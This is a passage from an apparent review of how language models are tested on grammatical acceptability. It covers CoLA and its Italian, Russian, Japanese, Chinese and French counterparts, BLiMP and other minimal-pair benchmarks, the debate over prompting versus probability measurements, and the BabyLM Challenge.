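| Real/fake network with language-model representations | 0.341 | 0.650 | 0.000 | 0.449 | 0.302 | −0.020 |

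The model with the best CoLA score did no better than guessing on questions and reflexives. The language model had the lowest CoLA score in the table but was by far the best on questions. Half the sentences in the question test are acceptable, so if a model wrongly accepts sentences as often as it wrongly rejects them, an MCC of 0.601 corresponds to about 80% correct and an MCC of 0 to 50%.

The question test is hard for a classifier because every short stretch of the bad sentence is good English. "What did John fry" is fine, and so is "did John fry the potato". To find the fault, a classifier has to recognise that "what" is already the object of "fry", which leaves no room for "the potato". A language model can find the fault more easily. The sentence is likely to end after "What did John fry", so the model should give "the" a low probability. The score that Warstadt and colleagues used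 depends on the least expected word in the sentence, so it would pick up this kind of fault.

The verb test had the opposite result, with every classifier trained on CoLA beating the language model. It covers differences like the one between "pop", which can appear with or without somebody who causes the popping, and "blow", which needs a subject that does the blowing. The classifiers probably did better because CoLA has many such examples, especially from Levin's book on verbs.

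Warstadt and colleagues suspect that the classifiers did badly on agreement and reflexives because CoLA contains few sentences whose only fault is the form of a word. This explanation fits the results on agreement, where the language model did much better than any classifier. It fits the results on reflexives less well, because the language model, which had not learned from CoLA's examples, also did badly on them, scoring only 0.152.

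The results on questions are a reason not to read too much into a classifier's failures. The classifier in the last row took its input from a language model trained on the same 100 million words as the one in the first row. That input probably contained information about questions, but the classifier did not learn to use it in its later training.

A model's overall score also depends partly on which publications the test sentences come from, because authors favour different constructions. Warstadt and colleagues tried five other random divisions of CoLA's 23 sources into familiar (in-domain) and unfamiliar (out-of-domain) ones, with 20 classifiers for each. In one division the average in-domain score was 0.162 higher than the out-of-domain score, and in another it was 0.024 lower.

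### The same test in other languages

Four teams built corpora modelled on CoLA, one each for Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. The Italian team copied most of its material by hand because few Italian linguistics textbooks were available in digital form (Trotta, Guarasci and colleagues, 2021, *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus*). The table gives the best MCCs each team reported.

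| Corpus | Sentences | Sources | Best model, in-domain | Best model, out-of-domain | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItaCoLA (Italian) | 9,722 | 12 linguistics publications | 0.603 | 0.198 | not measured |
| RuCoLA (Russian) | 13,445 | Linguistics publications and school exam tasks; machine-generated text | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.57 in-domain, 0.67 out-of-domain |
| JCoLA (Japanese) | 10,020 | Textbooks and handbooks; journal articles | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.437 in-domain |
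| CoLAC (Chinese) | 7,495 | A textbook, a handbook and 68 journal articles | 0.590 | no separate set | 0.651 |

These scores are hard to compare, partly because the labels differ. The low Italian out-of-domain score, for instance, comes from a separate set of 1,683 sentences from psycholinguistic experiments. People had rated these sentences from 1 to 7, and Trotta and colleagues counted an average of 3.5 or more as acceptable.

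The Russian results are the clearest example of a moderate overall gap that hides large ones. The best model's overall MCC was 0.54, and that of a group of linguistics and philology students was 0.63. But *RuCoLA* also gives the share of sentences that each labelled correctly, by type of fault:

| Russian sentences | Best model | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Faulty syntax | 66.8% | 80.1% |
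| Faulty word form | 44.4% | 81.5% |
| Faulty combination of meanings | 37.1% | 57.1% |
| Machine-generated nonsense | 63.4% | 84.5% |

The model recognised acceptable sentences more often than the students did, partly because it accepted too many sentences. It missed more than half of the word-form errors, which included mistakes like "louderer" in English, while the students missed a fifth.

In Japanese, the average score of nine models was 0.599 on simple sentences and 0.248 on the other constructions. Someya and colleagues found low scores on honorific verbs, whose form expresses respect for the subject. The honorific form is right in "Professor Ito praised Mary" but wrong in "Mary praised Professor Ito". Scores were also low on words such as "daremo" ("nobody"), which need a negative verb later in the sentence. They attribute both results to links between words that are far apart, though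 the corpus has only 12 out-of-domain sentences of the "daremo" type.

Someya and colleagues also try to explain why models did relatively well on pronouns and reflexives. They think it may be because 93% of those sentences are acceptable, but this is doubtful, since such a mix tends to lower the MCC. Only about seven of the 101 out-of-domain sentences in this class are unacceptable, and roughly half of those would be in the test set, so the score depends heavily on three or four sentences and is mostly noise.

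In Chinese, only ChatGPT was weak on questions. Hu and colleagues gave it five labelled examples and asked it to judge the sentences, and it scored 0.483 on the test set. On the 86 questions in the development set, it did much worse than two smaller models fine-tuned on the corpus. For example, it accepted an either-or question ending in "ma", a particle that belongs only in yes-no questions. Hu and colleagues suspect that its conversational training led it to overlook such errors. It did better than the smaller models on relative clauses and ellipsis, though these classes have only 18 and 13 sentences.

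The Italian results do not fit a simple rule that distant links are hard and local ones easy. The Italian BERT did best on subject-verb agreement and on clefts, which move a phrase to the front for emphasis ("It is the bull that Aurora has taken by the horns"). It did poorly on sentences that join a subject to a description with a verb like "be", whereas English models scored above 0.50 on them. "Simple" sentences were not especially easy, but Trotta and colleagues found that only 23% of these had no other label, and on that subset the score rose to 0.455. This suggests that part of the difference between English and Italian comes from how the two teams defined their classes.

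Beauchemin and Khoury (2025) reran these corpora in *QFrCoLA*, fine-tuning a model for each of eight languages with ten seeds. Their best test scores were 0.544 for English, 0.502 for Chinese, 0.446 for Italian and 0.382 for Russian. These are lower than the original teams' best scores, but the test sets were different and the models mostly small, so the lower scores do not mean that the task had become harder.

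Beauchemin and Khoury also tested several open models of about 7 billion weights without fine-tuning, and these had MCCs close to 0. That result is weak evidence that the models knew no grammar, because Beauchemin and Khoury used a standard classification tool designed for models trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and they had not trained these models for that.

Beauchemin and Khoury's own corpus has more than 25,000 French sentences from the advice pages of Quebec's language office and 2,675 from the Académie française. Its labels follow official norms, which CoLA's builders deliberately left out. Fine-tuned models did worst on expressions borrowed from English, such as "rencontrer les besoins", modelled on "meet the needs". Beauchemin and Khoury suspect such expressions are common in the models' training text. If so, a model that accepts them may agree with many speakers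 and still be wrong according to the corpus's labels.

Newer tests cover more languages. For *M-GATE* (2026), linguists wrote items in 30 languages, including Fijian, Kinyarwanda and Dzongkha, to test features that English lacks, so a model cannot do well just by knowing English grammar.

### Do the scores bear on whether grammar is inborn?

Warstadt and colleagues built CoLA partly to test Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus, that children hear too little to learn their grammar without inborn constraints. In the standard example, a child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could conclude either that English moves the first "is" to the front or that it moves the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results only for longer sentences such as "The dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the first "is" produces "\*Is the dog that barking is hungry?",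 while moving the main one produces "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" According to Chomsky, children may never hear a question that shows which rule is right, yet they don't choose the wrong one. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz objected in 2002 that nobody had shown such questions to be missing from what children hear.

A network that matched people with no built-in grammar and only a child's share of language would, Warstadt and colleagues say, limit the range of constructions to which the argument can apply. The networks that came close to people on CoLA did not meet these conditions. They learned from thousands of labelled sentences, which children do not have. BERT's pretraining text also ran to about 3.3 billion words, more than thirty times the estimate for a nine-year-old child. What follows from a score depends on these conditions:

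| Training | If the score is high | If the score is low |
|---|---|---|
| A child's amount of text, no labels | General learning is enough for the constructions tested | This network failed, but a better one might succeed |
| A child's amount of text, plus labels | The labels may have supplied what the text lacked | This network failed even with help that children do not get |
| Billions of words, plus labels | The patterns can be learned from text, but perhaps not from a child's share of it | Networks of this kind probably learn differently from children |

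High CoLA scores from 2019 belong in the bottom row, so they are weak evidence against inborn grammar. The strength of the evidence depends on the construction tested as well as the model's training. Children constantly hear sentences with the subject before the verb and the object after it, so they could learn this order without inborn knowledge. A network's near-perfect score on word order is irrelevant to the argument. Only success on constructions that children rarely hear would count against inborn grammar, and an overall CoLA score mixes these with everything else.

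Defenders of inborn grammar also reply that knowing a language includes knowing what its sentences mean, an objection that would hold even for a network trained on only as much language as a child encounters. Robert Berwick, Chomsky and two colleagues pointed out in 2011 that speakers take "Bo is easy to please" to mean that other people please Bo, but "Bo is eager to please" to mean that Bo does the pleasing. Both sentences are acceptable, so a model can label both correctly without knowing the difference. Warstadt and colleagues accept that CoLA cannot test this kind of knowledge.

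However, the models probably learned less from the labels than the number of labels suggests. Warstadt and colleagues got much of the effect with only 300 labels, fewer than 100 of which marked unacceptable sentences. It is hard to see how a model could learn English syntax from scratch with so few.

If that is right, a model trained on labels in one language should be able to judge sentences in another, because the labels mainly teach it what the task is. The evidence is mixed. Trotta and colleagues trained a multilingual model on English labels and tested it on Italian, and its MCC was only 0.114. Training on Italian and testing on English gave the same figure. Hu and colleagues found clearer transfer between English and Chinese. They conclude that the model had learned something general about acceptability in pretraining, though they could not measure how much with only two languages.

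The language model's 0.601 on the question test is the result closest to the top row of the table. The model was trained on about 100 million words of ordinary text, and labels were used only to set the pass mark. The test depends on links between words some distance apart, and the model scored well above guessing but well below what people would get. Its 0.152 on reflexives is close to failure. So general learning from about as much language as a child gets can capture some of these links, but nobody had shown in 2018 that it could capture all of them.

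The low scores of 2018 do not support inborn grammar much either. Within a year the mean score on CoLA rose from 0.320 for the LSTM to 0.582 for BERT, which had no built-in rules of English. A defender of inborn grammar could count the Transformer's ability to relate distant words as an endowment, since its designers put it there, but that ability is not specific to grammar, and Chomsky's argument requires knowledge that is. The stronger objection is that BERT had far more text than the LSTM as well as a different design, so the improvement does not show that a better network could have learned the grammar from as little language as a child gets.

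## How is acceptability tested now, and how do current models do?

Researchers now usually test acceptability by comparing a model's probabilities for minimal pairs, instead of training it to judge single sentences, as with CoLA. Recent models get most English pairs right. They are less reliable when asked whether a single sentence is acceptable, and their scores vary widely across languages.

### How BLiMP works

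The best-known test of this kind is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (BLiMP), which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues introduced (2019). Two of them, Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman, had also built CoLA. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Each set tests one contrast, and the sets fall into 12 groups.

Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000. The vocabulary lists each word's grammatical and semantic features, so the program can choose a verb that fits its subject. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ by at most one vocabulary item. The table shows a pair from each group, with the percentage of pairs that GPT-2 and the average person got right.

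| Group | Example | GPT-2 | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | Many girls insulted themselves/\*herself. | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Determiner and noun | Rachelle had bought that chair/\*chairs. | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subject and verb | These casseroles disgust/\*disgusts Kayla. | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Ellipsis | Anne's doctor cleans one important book and Stacey cleans a few. / \*Anne's doctor cleans one book and Stacey cleans a few important. | 86.6 | 85.0 |
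| Irregular forms | Aaron broke/\*broken the unicycle. | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Questions and gaps | Brett knew what/\*that many waiters find. | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Control and raising | There was bound/\*unable to be a fish escaping. | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him/\*himself. | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Polarity items | The truck has clearly/\*ever tipped over. | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing/\*boasting Mark. | 78.3 | 90.0 |
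| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than/\*at most six guys. | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? / \*Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All pairs | | 81.5 | 88.6 |

Twenty American native speakers judged five pairs from each set, and the majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of pairs. GPT-2 was 7 points behind a typical speaker and 15 points behind the majority vote, so the choice of human baseline matters as much here as it did for CoLA.

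The other models did worse than GPT-2. A model that looks back only four words scored 61.2%, which suggests that doing well on the test takes more than knowing which words tend to occur together. A recurrent network and a Transformer, each trained on roughly 100 million words of Wikipedia, scored just under 70%. GPT-2 was trained on about 8 billion words, and Warstadt and colleagues thought the extra data explained most of its lead. Four versions of GPT-2, with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, scored about the same.

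The hardest group was islands, which are phrases that a question word cannot leave. The models also failed on some sentence types in the other groups. In the group on questions and gaps, they mostly recognised that a sentence with "what" needs a gap later on, but failed when the bad sentence had a gap and no question word to fill it, as in "\*Brett knew that many waiters find". Warstadt and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had not learned one general rule connecting question words and gaps. GPT-2 was good at simple agreement but scored 22 points lower when a noun of the other number came between subject and verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake/\*bakes".

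### What BLiMP fixes and what it doesn't

BLiMP avoids several of CoLA's problems. Every pair has one good and one bad sentence, so guessing scores 50% and plain accuracy is a fair measure. Nobody fine-tunes the model, so there are no failed runs, a given model always gets the same score, and that score reflects only what the model learned in pretraining.

BLiMP's labels are also more reliable than CoLA's. The linguistics students' majority vote contradicted 13% of the CoLA labels they checked, while the crowd's majority vote contradicted fewer than 4% of BLiMP's. Part of the improvement comes from checking each BLiMP set on ordinary speakers and dropping two that failed. But the crowd had the easier task of choosing between two sentences, so the two percentages are not a direct comparison of label quality.

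The templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so any difference in probability must come from the grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues more broadly that the sentences often have little structural variety and implausible meanings. A set of 1,000 pairs from one template is therefore weaker evidence than 1,000 different examples would be. The equal-length requirement also excludes many constructions, including most kinds of ellipsis.

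SyntaxGym, an online platform that Jon Gauthier and colleagues released in 2020, is a smaller alternative. Linguists wrote its sentences by hand and avoided implausible ones. Its test suites cover constructions such as clefts, agreement across a relative clause and nested clauses. The suites divide each sentence into regions, and a model passes if its probabilities in particular regions are in the order that the grammar predicts. Unlike a comparison of whole sentences, this can show where a model reacts to a fault.

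### Asking the model or measuring its probabilities

By 2023, linguists had begun asking chatbots directly whether sentences were grammatical. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as measuring probabilities. They used 735 sentence pairs from SyntaxGym and BLiMP to test six models, three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three models from OpenAI.

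In one experiment the models judged each sentence separately, answering questions such as "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" In another they were shown both sentences and asked which was better. Each experiment used three wordings of the question. Comparing the sentences' probabilities nearly always gave the most accurate results, and the models' answers matched the probabilities less closely as the question moved further from simple word prediction. The first experiment favours probabilities, because that method always compares two sentences while the model had to judge one, so the second is fairer. Seeing both sentences helped every model that had done better than guessing, but probabilities were still generally more accurate.

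Chinese was an exception. In a small preliminary test, one OpenAI model chose the right sentence about 80% of the time when asked, but only 60% of the time when the choice was based on the probability it gave each sentence. Hu and Levy suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English, needed some Chinese text in the prompt to score Chinese sentences well.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) came to a much more negative conclusion about the models themselves in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They wrote or collected ten sentences for each of eight constructions, half of them grammatical. They then asked three OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 (davinci2), text-davinci-003 (davinci3) and the early version of ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence.

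The three models that Dentella and colleagues tested were right 59%, 56% and 57% of the time, and they often changed their answers when asked again. They answered yes to 75% of the questions, although half the sentences were ungrammatical. davinci3 answered yes to 89%, which, given its accuracy, means that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences were more accurate on the ungrammatical ones and changed their answers less often. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules of grammar.

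The human participants had an advantage over the models, though, because each saw ten examples of a single construction, some good and some bad, while the models were given all eight constructions mixed together. The participants could compare the sentences, and their accuracy improved as they went on.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 gave to the two. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre embedding, the nesting of clauses inside one another. People were 47% accurate on that construction, no better than guessing. The size of the difference in probability also predicted how many people accepted a sentence,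 with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the labels. Some of the sentences that Dentella and colleagues counted as ungrammatical used "themselves" for one person, which many speakers accept. Another 43% of participants had accepted was "Gary still perhaps drives to work". Dentella and colleagues attributed most disagreement with the labels to factors such as distraction and fatigue, whereas Hu and colleagues saw real differences between speakers.

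Finally, they gave the models the same question they had given people, who had to press C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards accepting sentences disappeared in all the models except davinci2. The two davinci models still scored close to chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the labels more often than people did.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that the new test was easier than judging a sentence on its own, which speakers can do. They argued that if probability measures grammaticality, some cut-off should separate the good sentences from the bad. The best cut-off they found classified only 60% of sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3.

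| Method | davinci2 | davinci3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about one sentence (Dentella and colleagues) | 59% | 56% |
| Best probability cut-off for one sentence (Leivada and colleagues) | 60% | 58% |
| Comparing the probabilities of two sentences (Hu and colleagues) | near 100% on most constructions | near 100% on most constructions |

They also found that Hu and colleagues had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer because it ended in C. That is a fair complaint, but the newer models still did better than the davinci models when such answers counted as wrong. A more serious doubt is that the test sentences had been public for months by then, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

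### Why a probability cut-off fails

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, by Hu, Levy, Mahowald and two others, answers the cut-off objection with a simple model of how sentences come about. A speaker has a message m, and usually expresses it correctly but sometimes makes an error. Let ε be the chance of an error and K the number of different errors possible. Then, for a correct sentence s and a version s' with one error,

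P(s) ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε)

P(s') ≈ P(m) × (1 − ε) × ε / K

Dividing the probability of the correct sentence by that of the faulty one gives K/ε, where K is the number of possible errors and ε is the share of sentences that have one. The probability of the message cancels, so the ratio depends only on the error. If one sentence in 100 has an error and there are 100 possible errors, the correct sentence is 10,000 times as probable as the faulty one.

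Two unrelated sentences have different messages, so the probabilities of those messages don't cancel out. With the same figures, a faulty sentence will still be more probable than a correct one whose message is 100,000 times rarer. For example, GPT-2 gave "\*The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons. We would therefore expect the probabilities of good and bad sentences to overlap even for a model that has learned the grammar.

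The results fit this account. Across five English datasets, including CoLA, no way of adjusting the probabilities of GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave a ROC AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The same models were right about 80% of the time on pairs. Differences in probability within a pair also correlated with differences in human ratings. This correlation weakened in English as the two sentences became less alike, as the account predicts, but not clearly in Chinese.

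*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) found a similar match for the patterns that verbs allow, such as "gave Andy a book" but not "donated Andy a book". Across 80 verbs, the probabilities of the open model LLaMA-2 7B correlated with human judgements at 0.79, and every model with more than a billion weights exceeded 0.70.

The two sides agree on most of the measurements. The davinci models did little better than guessing when asked to judge sentences, but they nearly always gave the acceptable sentence in a pair the higher probability. The two sides still disagree over which of these measures corresponds to a speaker's judgement.

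Hu and colleagues compare the models to people who speak well but can't state the rules of grammar. The comparison is not quite right, because Dentella and colleagues asked only for a yes or no, which speakers with no schooling can give. The davinci models did lack an ability that speakers have, but that doesn't mean they had learned no rules. Their success on the pairs would be hard to explain if they had learned none.

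### Looking inside the model

A network may also represent whether a sentence is grammatical without its answers or probabilities revealing this well. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made a damaged copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling a few neighbouring ones. They trained a simple classifier to tell the originals from the copies, using only the numbers that a language model computes internally as it reads the sentence. CoLA's builders had done something similar in 2018 when they trained networks on real and fake sentences.

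Although the classifier was not trained on linguists' examples, it separated good sentences from bad ones in CoLA, BLiMP and SyntaxGym better than probability did. It was worse than probability at identifying the more plausible of two grammatical sentences, which suggests that it responds more to form than to meaning.

A classifier trained on English also worked to some extent in other languages. The table gives ROC AUCs for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights.

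| Language | Probability per word | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Russian | 0.47 | 0.65 |

These scores are far from perfect, and for Dutch minimal pairs probability did slightly better than the classifier, at 86% against 84%. Still, the scores count against the linguist Roni Katzir's 2023 claim that the difference between grammatical and likely is "entirely foreign" to language models. Wang and colleagues found that the classifier's scores were only weakly related to probability, but they did not show that the models use the information the classifier picks up when they write or answer questions.

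### Minimal pairs in many languages

Researchers building minimal pairs in other languages have tried to avoid the problems of templates. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian test, takes sentences from ordinary text and introduces one error into each. It also screens out sentences that models are likely to have seen in training. *JBLiMP*, a Japanese test, takes its examples from linguistics publications, as CoLA does.

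*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) has the widest coverage, with more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages. A program made them from two large databases, one of sentences with their grammatical structure marked and one of word forms. To cover so many languages, it tests only whether verbs agree with their subjects in number, person and gender. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the test fairly simple, noting that models with only 125 million weights average 95.8% on European languages. By contrast, models have scored as low as 17% on some Japanese pairs with links between distant words, when guessing would score 50%.

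*BLiMPPI* (2026) shows how much scores depend on the construction tested. It tests polarity items, which are words such as "any" and "ever" that need a negative or similar word to support them. The next table compares it with MultiBLiMP in five languages. The first two columns of scores are averages over six models. The last two are polarity scores for a small "Goldfish" model, trained on one gigabyte of text in a single language, and for Llama 70B, a large general model.

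| Language | Agreement, six models | Polarity, six models | Polarity, Goldfish | Polarity, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 86.4 | 66.7 | 91.5 | 85.1 |
| Armenian | 91.8 | 73.4 | 95.2 | 92.9 |
| Greek | 98.6 | 87.5 | 93.1 | 92.0 |
| Slovak | 90.3 | 80.7 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Urdu | 95.4 | 86.1 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

The small model beat the large one in four of the five languages, so the amount of text in the right language seems to matter more than size. The low averages partly reflect one weak model. EuroLLM, built mainly for the languages of the European Union, got only 6% of the Icelandic pairs and 14% of the Armenian ones right. Scores that far below 50% mean the model must have been systematically choosing the wrong sentence, perhaps because it contained more familiar words. The Icelandic set also has only 47 pairs, so each pair changes the score by about two percentage points.

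### Current chatbots judging single sentences

The companies behind the strongest models mostly do not release the models' probabilities, so researchers can only test them by asking questions. Hu and Levy warned about this in 2023, when OpenAI removed access to the probabilities of one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

*M-GATE*, by researchers at the language-services company RWS, has the broadest results. Between March and July 2026 they asked 53 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, whether sentences in 30 languages had any grammar or spelling issues. Each language had 50 correct and 50 faulty sentences. The best MCC was 0.36, which with this even split means an accuracy of at most about 68%. Most models scored close to chance, even those that translated well.

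These scores are a poor guide to how often the models misjudge ordinary sentences, because the researchers chose sentences that were hard for models. Three linguists per language wrote candidate sentences and tried them on five mid-range models, and a sentence qualified only if at least two models got it wrong. Two other linguists checked each sentence, and about 83% passed. The researchers then kept the hardest ones. They tested whether this selection had unfairly lowered the scores of other models from the same companies as the five, and found a clear effect for Meta, DeepSeek and xAI but almost none for Google and OpenAI, whose models were among the best.

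The newer models still accepted faulty sentences more often than they rejected correct ones, as the davinci models had. Dentella and colleagues had asked whether a sentence was correct, so accepting it meant answering "yes", whereas in M-GATE it means answering "no". The newer models' bias is therefore towards accepting the sentence, not towards the word "yes". One cause may be that models are trained on far more correct text than text marked as wrong.

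M-GATE also measures something slightly different from CoLA. Its labels follow the official standard of each language, and the linguists were told to look for mistakes that native speakers commonly make. The English items include errors that many speakers would not notice, such as dangling modifiers and failure to use the subjunctive in "it is important that he go". M-GATE gives no score for ordinary speakers, so it can't show how far the models' scores are from theirs.

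Many recent models can reason before answering, which reliably improved translation but helped less with grammar and made some models worse. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) suggests one reason. When models explained their judgements, they often began by paraphrasing or translating the sentence, which removed the feature that made it acceptable or unacceptable. The paper proposes having a model explain the relevant rule first and then apply it. Smaller models had the most difficulty. In *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), Dentella and colleagues similarly found that larger models did better but still not as well as people.

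### Models trained on a child's share of language

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that started in 2023, also regularly uses minimal pairs. Entrants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. A child hears 10 million words by some age between two and five, and 100 million by about 12. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), about 56% of the competition's text is transcribed speech, and about 40% is speech or writing suitable for children.

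*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the BabyLM competition aims to find cheaper ways of training models and to find out what a learner needs to acquire syntax from so little language. The second aim bears more directly on whether grammar is inborn than CoLA did, because the models get no acceptability labels. BabyLM averages the scores for BLiMP's 67 sets and adds a supplement of five tests on dialogue and questions.

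A high score would still not mean that a model had learned as a child does. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that entrants may train on the text ten times and use as much computing power as they like. Children also hear speech in situations that help them work out its meaning. The organisers have therefore added tests of other ways in which models might resemble people, such as whether a model assigns low probability to the words that slow human readers down.

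A change to a model can improve its results on one of these measures and worsen them on another. In the work on fleeting memory, giving a Transformer a memory that fades, as a person's does, improved its language learning but made it worse at predicting reading times. In 2025 the organisers ranked systems separately on language tasks and on similarity to people.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a multilingual edition of the competition, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate one for Chinese. One track of the Chinese competition combines Chinese minimal pairs with tasks from CLUE, a Chinese suite modelled on GLUE.

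### Where CoLA is still used

The BabyLM Challenge does not use CoLA, although Warstadt is one of the organisers. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the seven fine-tuning tasks in the 2026 competition, which all come from GLUE or SuperGLUE and include RTE and the Winograd schemas. The competition tests acceptability only through BLiMP, without fine-tuning.

General benchmarks that include acceptability have made the same choice. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a suite covering many kinds of task, used BLiMP and compared the average probability per token of the two sentences in each pair. M-GATE now reports acceptability alongside translation on a public leaderboard, but it uses its own sentences, which RWS keeps private so that they do not end up in training data. CoLA's training sentences and their labels have been public since 2018, so a recent model's high score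 could partly reflect memorization.

CoLA is still used in research on training methods because it is part of GLUE, and researchers who compare ways of fine-tuning a model often run the whole suite. Zhou and colleagues' 2025 work on random seeds is one example. Newer acceptability tests also follow CoLA's design. *DaLA* (2025) does so for Danish, with errors modelled on ones that people make.

CoLA is also used only to test methods, which reverses its original purpose. Wang and colleagues used it this way, as did the 2025 work on probability, which tested its method on CoLA's 8,551 training sentences. Linguists' examples vary in their constructions and in what is wrong with them, so they are still useful for checking a method developed on other data.
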